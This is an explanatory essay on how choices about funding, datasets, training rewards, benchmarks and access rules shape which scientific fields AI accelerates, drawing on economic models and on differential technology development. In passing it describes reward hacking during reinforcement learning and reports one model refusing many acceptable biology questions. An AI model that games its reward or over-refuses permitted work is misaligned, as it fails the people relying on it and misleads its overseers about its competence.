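# How the fields chosen for AI research steer which sciences advance

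## What it means for AI's objectives to steer science

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in many kinds of scientific work, from searching the literature to writing analysis code and proving theorems. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, a yearly statistical survey, counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than the year before. AI-related work makes up 5.8% to 8.8% of research output, depending on the field, up from less than 1% in 2010. The *domain scope* of an AI system is the set of fields that people target through its funding, data, training tasks, tests and the rules on who may use it.

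The people who make those five decisions often don't consider science policy. A company that buys programming exercises to improve a coding assistant, for example, also has a small influence on which scientists will find the model useful.

Two invented fields illustrate how this works. In *layout theory*, researchers look for the shortest wiring that joins a set of points without crossings, and a program can check any proposed layout and measure its length in a second. In *frailty nutrition*, researchers study which diets prevent falls among people over 80 by putting several hundred volunteers on different diets and counting their falls for two years.

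### How a model learns from a score

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers then often train it further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a *verifiable reward* when a computer can calculate it automatically, for example by comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program against tests.

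*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in detail. The company gave its model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, not on the quality of the reasoning. Each answer's credit was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every right answer gets a credit of +1.73 and every wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

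DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, about 5.3 million answers in all. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

One processor could compute 5.3 million scores for layout theory in about two months, and three hundred could do it in an afternoon. Researchers in frailty nutrition could not obtain that many scores. DeepSeek generated its answers in rounds of 8,192, so 5.3 million answers took 650 rounds. If each score were the outcome of a two-year trial, the same training would take 1,300 years, even with all 8,192 trials in a round running at the same time.

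For general tasks such as writing, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards from a separate grading model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. It used these rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer use can lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task any better. A nutrition laboratory that used one model to grade the plausibility of another's diets would face the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that even a sound automatic check usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. For example, finding the shortest known layout may not help layout theorists understand why it is short.

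Much of the current research use of AI relies on *agents*, which are models that take a series of actions with tools, such as running code, to finish a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among these tools, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition that agents work with little or no human oversight. In layout theory, an agent can complete the whole research cycle overnight. It writes a search program, runs it, checks the length of the best layout, changes the program and starts again. In frailty nutrition, an agent can read the earlier trials, draft a protocol and write the statistical code, but the trial itself then takes two years. The trial is the *bottleneck*, the step that limits the speed of the whole process.

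Real research agents mostly iterate in response to the kind of number that layout theory provides. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, examined nine systems whose results feed back into their next round of work. In seven of them, a metric or a numerical fit triggered the next round, and none of the seven was shown to revise a scientific hypothesis.

### Why developers build what they can score

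The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei names five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than just passed or failed. Layout theory has all five. In frailty nutrition, people agree that fewer falls are better, but checks are slow, expensive and noisy. Wei gives a similar example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which takes years to test for health benefits.

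Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task if it can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. Skill at other tasks has to come from generalization or from imitating people, which he considers weaker.

Wei's "law" is a rule of thumb, and part of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wei observes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also thinks that benchmarks are less likely to become popular if they are hard to verify. If so, models have been tested on few hard-to-verify tasks.

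Costs have the same effect. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at companies that build training tasks and at AI developers that use them. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. By one estimate, the computing used to train on each task costs about $2,400, so a task with a faulty grader can waste more than its purchase price. The first tasks were in mathematics and coding, and the growth is now in office work such as expense reports and spreadsheets. One founder said that AI companies look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Layout theory could also fail that test on value, because another interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said that skill in them carries over less well to other work.

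Developers sometimes say outright which fields they have chosen. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a Google DeepMind agent that improves computer programs by proposing changes and keeping those that score well. A person defines the problem and writes the scoring function. They write that tasks with manual experiments are "out of our scope" because the agent needs automatic scoring, so they concentrated on mathematics, computer science and the optimization of computer systems. Google Cloud, in its *Use case qualification criteria*, asks customers for a score that typically arrives within a few minutes, which would rule out a nutrition trial.

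### Five points at which people set domain scope

**Funding goals** come earliest. Suppose a foundation offers three-year grants for "AI-driven discovery" and wants results by the end. A layout group can promise dozens of results in that time. A nutrition group needs a year to recruit volunteers and two more to follow them, which leaves no time to act on the outcome. The grant terms therefore favor the layout group, even though the call for proposals mentions neither field. If the foundation had asked for fewer broken hips among older people instead, the money would have gone to the nutrition group.

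Funders can also pay for the groundwork that makes a field suitable for AI. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) gives the example of CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins before the measured shapes are released. The US National Institutes of Health supported CASP from 1994 to 2025, and the contest laid the groundwork for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

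Datasets determine what a model can learn about a field. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, held seven structures in 1971 and now holds more than 230,000, in standard formats and with expert curation. A layout theorist can produce new data by running a program, but a nutritionist may have sixty old trials that counted falls in sixty slightly different ways, and someone has to reconcile the records before anyone can train a model on them. Reconciling records is slow. Channing and Ghosh cite an effort to harmonize nine files from a cancer imaging archive, which took 329.5 hours over six months and found only 41 data fields shared by three or more files. If a funder paid for the same work in frailty nutrition, a developer could train a model to predict falls from diet and health records, and researchers could use it to decide which diets to test in a trial.

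At the third point, **training rewards**, a developer has to specify how to score the model's work. For layout theory, this takes an afternoon. For frailty nutrition, the developer needs a proxy that can be measured sooner, perhaps grip strength after six weeks, or agreement with the result of an old trial that the model has not seen. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a reward derived from citations was used to train a model to judge and propose research ideas, a task with no answer key. Developers can therefore partly make up for the lack of a verifiable reward, but the substitutes introduce their own biases. Citations favour what a research community already likes, and grip strength favours diets that build muscle even if dizziness causes most of the falls.

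A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems and guide development. Once someone publishes a benchmark for layout theory, developers can see where their models fail, buy training tasks to fix the failures and advertise the improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a model for biology and drug discovery partly through its results on two public benchmarks, which cover data analysis and laboratory tasks such as protocol design. The announcement puts the time from finding a drug target to regulatory approval at roughly 10 to 15 years in the United States, and the model addresses the early part of that process. Someone could also quickly write a benchmark for frailty nutrition using questions about published trials, but models that got better at recalling trials would not necessarily be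 able to find a diet that works.

Access rules take effect last, once a model is ready for use. They seldom affect layout theorists but do affect biologists, because knowledge about disease can be used both to protect and to harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organizations must apply for the model and may qualify for one of two tiers, Discovery or Research, with separate approval for the more capable one. Academic laboratories at US universities have their own application route. Access rules can also favour a chosen field. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access for vetted developers working on biological defence, as part of defensive acceleration, the effort to speed up protective technologies.

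General-purpose models have access rules too, and companies can change them within days. The biosecurity group SecureBio runs a test called BioTIER, which includes biology questions a model should answer and dangerous ones it should refuse. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the acceptable questions on October 29, 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing almost all the dangerous ones. SecureBio traced the change to the filters around the model. The model might have refused a nutritionist's question about bacteria in soft foods in October but answered it the following week.

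However, that model is an outlier. Most of the 52 models in *BioTIER* (2026) answered the large majority of benign questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 97.2% for its own model and 97.7% to 100% for the others it compared. On this evidence, access rules are a serious obstacle for biologists who depend on particular models but a minor one for the rest.

### Three claims that people run together

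Channing and Ghosh observe that the benefits of AI are concentrated in fields with good data and well-coordinated researchers. They argue that the main constraints are often social and institutional, and they call for shared benchmarks, better data standards and funding for problems that many fields share. The observation, the diagnosis and the recommendations may all be right, but each needs its own justification.

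The claim that AI speeds up fields unequally needs evidence on how long each field takes to get from a question to an answer that specialists accept. Most of the available numbers measure something else, such as adoption. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that adoption of AI in 2024 differed widely between fields and was generally below 5%, with neuroscience, cardiology, computer science and business studies among the leaders. The AI Index reports higher figures, for a later year and a different set of fields. Neither source measures speed, and a field can publish many more papers that use AI without its researchers getting the results they want any sooner.

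The inequality follows from choices as well as from the nature of the fields. Nature clearly plays a part, since falls take time to happen, but the later history of AlphaEvolve suggests how far choices can stretch the limit. A year after its developers had concentrated on mathematics and computing, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported help with Erdős problems in mathematics and 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. On a planning problem for electricity grids, the share of cases in which a model found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%. In genetics and power engineering, people had found software tasks that a computer could score. In frailty nutrition, similar choices could speed up the design of a trial and the analysis of its results, but the two years in between would remain unless researchers found a reliable early sign of later falls, and showing that the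 sign was reliable would itself take trials.

The hardest of these questions is how much of the gap different choices could close. Channing and Ghosh rely largely on histories of successes such as CASP and the Protein Data Bank. These show that patient investment can come before a breakthrough, but they provide little evidence of how often it does, because people don't write histories of well-kept databases that led to nothing.

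Measurement alone cannot settle the claim that *someone should choose differently*. The claim also needs a standard of value, such as the burden of disease (the years of healthy life lost to an illness) or the reduction of some danger, a reason to think present choices fall short of that standard, a person or body able to change them, and a method that works. Someone can accept that AI favours some fields, and that people made it so, and still think the present allocation is about right. Fields whose results can be checked may yield the most knowledge per dollar, the skills learned there may carry over to other fields, and a committee might choose worse than the developers do. Someone who thinks the gap between fields is entirely natural may also want a change. For example, if AI makes every part of medical research cheap except the trials, that is a fair argument for spending more on trials.

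### What each kind of evidence can establish

The most direct way to find out what an intervention causes is to assign it at random. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports an experiment that sent randomly chosen authors AI-written feedback on their draft papers, covering more than 31,000 drafts in 150 fields. Authors who received it used language models more in their later papers, and because they were chosen at random, the feedback is the likely cause. Nobody can randomly assign a thirty-year funding programme or a Protein Data Bank, so most knowledge about steering science rests on less direct evidence.

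| Kind of evidence | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Economic models | Which fields speed up if the stated assumptions hold |
| Arguments | Whether a recommendation follows from its premises, and which premises matter most |
| Benchmark audits | Which fields and skills the tests cover or leave out |
| Experiments | What a change causes under the conditions of the experiment |
| Counts of papers | How AI use and research topics differ between fields and over time, though seldom why |
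| Natural experiments | What an outside event caused, provided that the affected and unaffected cases would otherwise have developed alike |
| Funding records | What funders paid for, whatever came of it |
| Case records | That something can happen, and by what steps, but not how often |
| Evaluations of past policy | Whether an earlier attempt to redirect research worked in its own setting |

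## What economic models predict about which fields speed up

Economic models predict how much AI speeds up a field, given assumptions about how its work is structured or what buyers pay for. Of the four models most relevant here, the bottleneck formula and the search model start from the structure of the work, while directed technical change and the multitask model start from what scientists and companies are rewarded for.

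### Slow steps and the limits they set

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of a field's work *k* times faster and leaves the rest as it was. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − s) for the unchanged part and s/k for the faster part, so the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component helps a whole machine.

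A study in frailty nutrition might take nine months of reading, planning and statistics, a year of recruiting and two years of follow-up. The desk work is 20% of the 45 months, so s = 0.2. If AI does it 20 times faster, the nine months shrink to about two weeks and the study takes 36.5 months, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. In layout theory, searching, coding and checking might make up 95% of the work. With s = 0.95 and the same k of 20, the denominator is 0.05 + 0.0475, and the field moves about 10 times faster.

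Better AI widens the gap. As k grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 20 in layout theory and 1.25 in frailty nutrition. The nutritionists would gain more from a register of willing volunteers than from better AI. If the register cut recruitment from twelve months to three, the study would take 27.5 months with the same AI, a speed-up of 1.6.

The formula assumes laboratories keep spending their money as before. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, drops that assumption. In his model, a laboratory spreads a fixed budget over many tasks, and a parameter θ sets how badly a weak task holds back the others. At θ = −1, the tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, the laboratory moves the savings to the slow ones, and the speed-up becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/√k)², where s is the share of spending on the tasks that AI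 improves.

| | k = 20, spending fixed | k = 20, savings moved | k unlimited, spending fixed | k unlimited, savings moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frailty nutrition (s = 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Layout theory (s = 0.95) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 400 |

Savings speed up a field only if spending them makes the work go faster. A nutrition group can pay for more recruiting clinics, but more money can't shorten a two-year follow-up, so the columns with fixed spending are probably more accurate for nutrition. The 400 also looks unrealistic if the last 5% of layout theory consists of a few specialists reading proofs and deciding what they mean.

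To gauge how strong bottlenecks are in real research, Jones relies on an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the median one. These estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so they are only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly that fast.

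Jones concludes that super-intelligent AI could enormously speed up fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design. Drug development and particle physics might speed up only modestly, because experiments make up so much of the work. In one calculation with θ = −1, AI must take over roughly half of the research tasks people now do to speed up progress tenfold, however good it is at those tasks. If it takes over 90% of them, progress speeds up by a factor of at most 225.

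Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy over time. When machines do part of the research, the long-run flow of new ideas is proportional to C × S × A^φ. Here S is the number of researchers, C rises as machines take over more tasks, and A^φ describes how much the existing stock of ideas, A, helps or hinders the search for new ones. A single burst of automation raises C once, which lifts the level of knowledge but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged when φ is below 1. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so C keeps growing and the growth rate stays higher. If machines do all the research, the number of researchers no longer limits it, and growth becomes explosive when φ is positive.

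For a single field, this suggests checking whether s keeps rising. Suppose nutritionists could hand a tenth of their remaining work to very fast machines each year. Their maximum speed-up would rise from 1.25 to about 3.6 in ten years. A more capable AI that did only the original desk work could not raise it above 1.25.

Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, considers faster economic growth distinctly possible but expects such "weak links" to delay it. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, cite his result that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. The simple formula gives the same answer for s = 1/3 and unlimited k.

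### Research as a search through combinations

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages and multiply the productivity of each:

ω = α × β × γ × δ.

In one example, a team is looking for a drug that binds to a faulty protein. The team first needs a question, and α is the chance of finding one in a given period. Questions come from patterns in data or from surprises, which are observations that contradict an accepted theory.

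The next step is an idea, which the model treats as a combination of existing ideas. Ten ideas can combine in 1,023 ways and twenty in more than a million, far too many to examine. The economists therefore assume, partly to keep the mathematics simple, that the number of combinations a team can usefully search grows only in proportion to the number of ideas. The parameter β measures how well those combinations are selected.

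The remaining stages are design and testing. Suppose one molecule in a million binds to the protein. A team that picks at random has a success rate, γ, of one in a million and needs about a million tests. At ten tests a day (δ), that takes 274 years. If an AI model proposes candidates with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the team needs about 1,000 tests, or 100 days.

AI helps most at the design stage. Agrawal and colleagues take three conditions for this from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: the space of possibilities must be too large to search exhaustively, the goal must be clear enough to train a model on, and there must be enough real or simulated data. Much of biology meets all three. Their main example is AlphaFold. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) finds that basic research has shifted towards less-studied proteins since AlphaFold.

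Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to bring smaller gains in theoretical physics than in data-rich biology. Theorists search among concepts with few anomalies to guide them, so a model trained on past data can help little at the question and idea stages. Experimental physicists, by contrast, have plenty of data and already use AI to filter trillions of particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider.

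This conflicts with the bottleneck formula. Theoretical physics has hardly any slow physical steps, so on Benjamin Jones's reasoning it belongs with pure mathematics among the likely winners. The two models agree about software. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that AI can go through all four stages there thousands of times without touching the physical world.

The models also treat slow tests differently. Agrawal and colleagues write that a bottleneck at any stage can hold back the whole process, but in their equation a thousandfold rise in γ raises ω a thousandfold, however slow the testing. This is partly because ω measures output per scientist, and in the model a higher γ reduces the number of scientists needed to run the tests. A smaller team makes a project cheaper, but the project may not finish any sooner.

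Still, the search model includes a benefit that Amdahl's law leaves out, which is that AI can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose one diet in ten prevents falls, and nutritionists test diets one after another in three-year trials. They would need 30 years on average to find one that works. If AI helped them choose diets with a one-in-two chance of working, they would need six years on average, even though each trial still took three years. Amdahl's law omits this fivefold gain because it holds the number of trials fixed.

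The gain depends on predictions being right outside the computer, and simulated data that satisfy Hassabis's conditions can still lead chemists to the wrong materials. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to screen materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics objected that the suggested materials did not bind the gas well enough, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that the aim had been to test techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively.

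The ranking of fields in *AI in Science* is a reasoned judgment. Nobody has yet measured the four terms field by field, and Agrawal and colleagues call for studies that would. They also assume that AI will continue to lack some of the judgment scientists use to form hypotheses, but their own example gives reason for caution. On ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from two or three cases, leading models scored no more than about 9% in early 2024, and a specialized system reached 87.5% by the end of the year. On a harder version, scores rose from low single digits in 2025 to 54.2% by January 2026, compared with 60% for an individual person. A forecast for theoretical physics that relies on AI continuing to lack this judgment could quickly become outdated.

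### Where the profits are

The theory of *directed technical change* explains why someone would build an AI system for biology rather than for physics, which neither of the previous models does. It treats the choice of what to invent as a response to profit. In *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the economist Daron Acemoglu identifies two forces. The price effect draws inventors towards whatever is scarce and therefore expensive, while the market-size effect draws them towards whatever is abundant, because more people will use the invention. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily users can substitute one thing for the other.

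*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) models a fixed number of scientists who choose between two technologies. The payoff from working on a technology is η × N^δ × π, where η is how readily research in that area produces inventions, N is how advanced the technology already is, δ is how much past advances help, and π is the profit on each invention. Scientists move between the two technologies until the payoffs are equal. If past advances help enough and users can substitute one technology for the other easily enough, all research ends up in one technology instead. Acemoglu's estimates for health, energy and automation are all below the levels at which this happens.

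Medicine provides good evidence that larger and more profitable markets attract more research. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used changes in the age distribution of the American population to estimate that a 1% larger market leads to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Amy Finkelstein found that clinical trials for certain vaccines became 2.5 times as likely after policy changes made the vaccines more profitable.

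Acemoglu argues that the market can choose the wrong direction because profit differs from social value. Companies ignore harm to third parties, such as the damage from carbon emissions. They also favour products with a high *markup*, the amount by which the price exceeds the cost of production. If only markups differ, the socially best ratio of technology 2 to technology 1, divided by the ratio that the market produces, is

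[(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ)),

where μ is the markup and σ measures how easily one technology's specialized labour can replace the other's. For preventive medicine Acemoglu estimates a markup of 46%, and for curative medicine 170%. The bracket is then about 0.50. With σ = 1.10 and δ = 0.07 the exponent is about 1.2, which gives a result of about 0.43. In other words, the best ratio of curative to preventive technology would be less than half the actual one. Acemoglu puts the loss at 5% to 6% of the value of health care consumption.

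These figures are rough because the markups come from the accounts of companies that Acemoglu sorted into preventive and curative groups, and many companies do some of both. He asks readers to treat the results "with ample caution". The direction of the bias is easier to believe than its size. Research on cancer treatments, where patent terms favour drugs for late-stage disease, suggests a bias in the same direction.

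Frailty nutrition has a large market, since most people hope to live past 80, but companies can't charge a high markup on foods such as lentils. A company that wanted to prevent falls would earn more by developing a drug that builds muscle. AI developers face a similar choice when they buy training tasks. If programmers pay more for a good model than nutritionists do, developers will buy programming tasks next, and the resulting skill may make further progress in programming cheaper.

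Acemoglu argues that prestige can also distort the choice, because many AI researchers most admire systems that match people at a task. This steers effort towards replacing workers and away from tools that would help them. He leaves this effect out of his estimates because outsiders cannot easily tell a promising research programme from a fad. For the same reason, he does not want governments to choose which programmes to back, which they have often done badly. He would leave experimentation to companies and scientists and correct only measurable distortions.

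### Paying for what can be measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model explains how a reward can do harm even when it works as intended. An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure performance on only one. Rewarding the measured task more strongly increases effort on it, and if the tasks compete for the worker's time, effort on the other falls. Their best-known example is a teacher who neglects curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on test scores.

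The same logic applies to a company that trains an AI system for research. Let x be its effort on answers that a computer can check and y its effort on judging which experiments are worth running. Suppose these efforts cost ½x² + ½y² + gxy, where g measures how much they compete. With g = 0.5 and a reward of 1 per unit of each, the company chooses x = y = 0.67. If a popular benchmark raises the reward for checkable answers to 1.5, x doubles to 1.33 and y halves to 0.33. If that reward rises to 2, y falls to zero, even though the reward for judgment is still 1.

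The conclusion depends on the sign of g. If work on checkable answers makes good judgment easier to develop, g is negative and raising the measured reward increases both. With g = −0.5, raising the reward from 1 to 1.5 increases y from 2 to 2.33. Whether training on mathematics and code holds back other sciences therefore depends on transfer, the improvement in one field that comes from training in another, which the multitask model alone does not determine.

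Holmström and Milgrom also show that when the unmeasured task is essential and the tasks compete for an employee's attention, the best contract may be a fixed salary with no bonus. A salary works because employees do some of both tasks for their own reasons. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent, since a model learns nothing when every answer earns the same reward. A funder could still take this approach with the company developing the model, by paying it for a general research tool without tying the payment to a benchmark.

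Agrawal and colleagues suspect a bias of this kind in AI for science. They note that benchmarks tend to favour tasks where AI replaces people over tasks where it assists them, possibly because assistance is harder to test. They raise this as a concern but do not measure it. The suspected bias resembles the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look instead of where the answer is likely to be.

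### Does the field or the objective decide?

The four models are partly compatible. A two-year trial limits how fast a study can go no matter what anyone funds, while rewards influence how many studies people start and whether anyone builds AI to help with them. The main disagreement is over how much of s and k is fixed. Benjamin Jones treats the range and quality of AI's skills as given, while Acemoglu treats them as inventions that somebody found profitable to make. If Acemoglu is right, the 20% for frailty nutrition might be low partly because nobody has paid for AI that could recruit volunteers.

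Totals of discoveries cannot show whether a field advances quickly because its problems are easy or because they pay well, since η and π multiply each other in Acemoglu's equation. A better test would change one and hold the other fixed. For example, a funder could pay for datasets and training tasks in a laboratory science without changing how its experiments work. If the time from question to accepted answer hardly changed, the physical steps were the constraint. In another laboratory science, robots might make experiments ten times faster while funding and rewards stayed the same. If progress still lagged, incentives were probably the constraint.

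Comparing fields could also help. Researchers in commercial software and in an obscure branch of logic can both check their results by computer. The bottleneck formula therefore implies similar speed-ups for the two, whereas directed technical change implies that software speeds up more because it has more customers. If logic sped up as much as software, either objectives mattered little or skills from software carried over to logic, and only experiments on transfer could show which. Theoretical physics has few physical delays but little data to learn from, so its progress would distinguish the bottleneck formula from the search model.

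The models also differ on where money goes once AI makes part of research cheap. In Jones's model, laboratories spend the savings on whatever is still slow, so the share of medical research budgets that goes to trials should rise. In the multitask model, that share could fall if funders reward output that is easy to count, because an institute can produce more papers from cheap analysis than from another trial. Agrawal and colleagues describe a similar risk in materials science, where AI may draw researchers into designing new compounds and leave too few to make them. Budgets and job advertisements would show which is happening.

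For slow sciences, the most useful number may be the success rate of experiments that AI helped to choose. If AI does not raise that rate, frailty nutrition stays close to the 1.25 limit until someone finds a faster way to run trials. If AI raises it a lot, the field could advance several times faster without faster trials, and it would matter a great deal whether anyone had trained a model to predict trial results.

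## The case for putting defensive research first, and its rivals

Markets tend to underpay for safety. Acemoglu's estimates suggest that this happens in preventive medicine, and Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Some people conclude that funders and AI developers should put defensive research first. This policy is usually called *differential technology development*, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it.

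### A policy about order

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the policy in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom argues that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and profitable, and with the most dangerous technologies a single breach could be fatal. Governments and funders have more influence over how quickly each technology arrives, and so perhaps over which comes first. Bostrom would delay the dangerous ones and hasten those that protect people from them. In biology, he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and hold back biological weapons for as long as possible.

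History partly supports the premise about bans. Sandberg reviews past attempts in *Differential Technology Development* and finds that bans can work when the equipment is large and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single body makes the decision. Governments agreed in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons, and interest in them appears to have stayed low. The United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom gives up on bans too easily. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as door locks are even though they don't stop a determined burglar. AI needs scarce chips and easily copied software, so a restriction might work on the chips but fail on the software.

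Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, apply the idea to whole portfolios of technologies. They would bring forward three kinds: safety technologies, which modify the source of the danger, as carbon capture does to a power plant; defensive technologies, which limit the harm without changing its source; and substitutes, which deliver the same benefit with less risk. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives seat belts and solar power as examples. Solar power is also good evidence that long-term support can change the order in which technologies develop. The price of a solar module fell by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments, but somebody had to pay for solar power in the early years, when it could not compete.

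The proposal has become more modest. The original version of *Differential technology development* (2022) presented a "principle" of responsible innovation. By December 2023, Sandbrink and colleagues described it as one lens for generating options, which people should then weigh against other considerations. The later version is easier to defend because it doesn't imply that every defensive project deserves priority.

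Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a political purpose. He introduced *d/acc* in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism and developed it in *d/acc* (2025), which gives the full name as decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that free and decentralized societies can look after themselves when defence is easy, but that people must live with constant danger or accept a protector who may never give up power when attack is easy. He therefore wants defences that work without a trusted authority, such as open-source vaccine recipes, cheap air testers and secure software.

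This makes d/acc narrower than Bostrom's policy. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce many risks, whereas Buterin treats extreme central surveillance as a danger in itself. A funder who agrees with both of them about the chance of a pandemic could still struggle to decide whether to pay for a national system that tracks infected people.

### The timing condition

Suppose criminals will have an AI system for breaking into hospital computers in 30 months, and hospitals will have one that repairs the same flaws in 36. Let *D* be the time until the defence is in place, *A* the time until the attack is available, and *d* and *a* the fractions by which some programme speeds up the work on each. The defence arrives first if

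D/(1 + d) < A/(1 + a).

A programme that speeds up the defensive work by 25% shortens it from 36 months to 28.8 (36/1.25). If the criminals gain nothing from the programme, their system still takes 30 months, and the hospitals are ready first. If the programme also speeds up the criminals' work by 10%, their system arrives after 27.3 months, before the hospitals are ready.

The defenders' lead is small. If the criminals gain just 4.2%, a sixth of what the defenders gain, both systems are ready at the same time. Starting the programme six months late also eliminates the lead. The remaining 30 months of defensive work then take 24, so the hospitals are ready in month 30, the same month as the criminals.

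However, nobody knows *A* to the month, which makes the case less fragile. Suppose the attack is equally likely to come at any time between months 20 and 40. Without the programme, the hospitals have a 20% chance of being ready first. With it, they have a 56% chance, or 42% if the criminals' work also goes 10% faster. Any programme that speeds up defence more than attack improves the hospitals' odds of being ready first. But if they still aren't ready in time, the attack comes sooner than it would have without the programme.

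To judge which arrives first, Bostrom compares the moment when people have *deployed* a defence with the moment when many independent groups can get the weapon. A repair tool that works in a laboratory but that no hospital has installed does not count as having arrived.

### Tools worth speeding up

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply this reasoning to AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that when AI is improving rapidly, even a small speed-up could decide which of two capabilities comes first. They recommend three classes of application.

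*Epistemic* tools, such as AI forecasters and fact-checkers, help people foresee problems and judge them well. *Coordination* tools help people reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator could process each side's confidential information without revealing it, and an AI inspector could check that countries were obeying a treaty. *Risk-targeted* tools deal with a specific danger, for example by automating research on AI safety, protecting models from theft or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

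Some classes are more clearly defensive than others. DNA screening acts directly on a known danger. A negotiation tool could help two rival states avoid a race, but it could also help a small group of officials seize power. Forethought acknowledges this and adds that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats. The timing condition is hard to apply to such tools because the same system can be used for defence or attack, depending on the dispute.

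Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt then list the inputs that people can change, and in the hospital example these would work as follows:

- **Data and evaluation.** A funder could pay engineers to collect thousands of software flaws with correct repairs, and write a test that checks whether a repair leaves the medical equipment working. Developers could then train and compare models on the task.
- **Scaffolding**, the software built around a model. Engineers could connect an existing model to the hospital's records of its machines, so that it knows which ones are safe to restart. The next generation of models might make this work obsolete, but it could still help at a critical time.
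- **Compute**, the processing power that AI runs on. As AI does more of the research, whoever allocates compute increasingly decides which fields advance. An AI company could promise some of it to hospital security.
- **Readiness to adopt.** Managers could approve a repair system, train staff and settle the contracts before the tool is finished.

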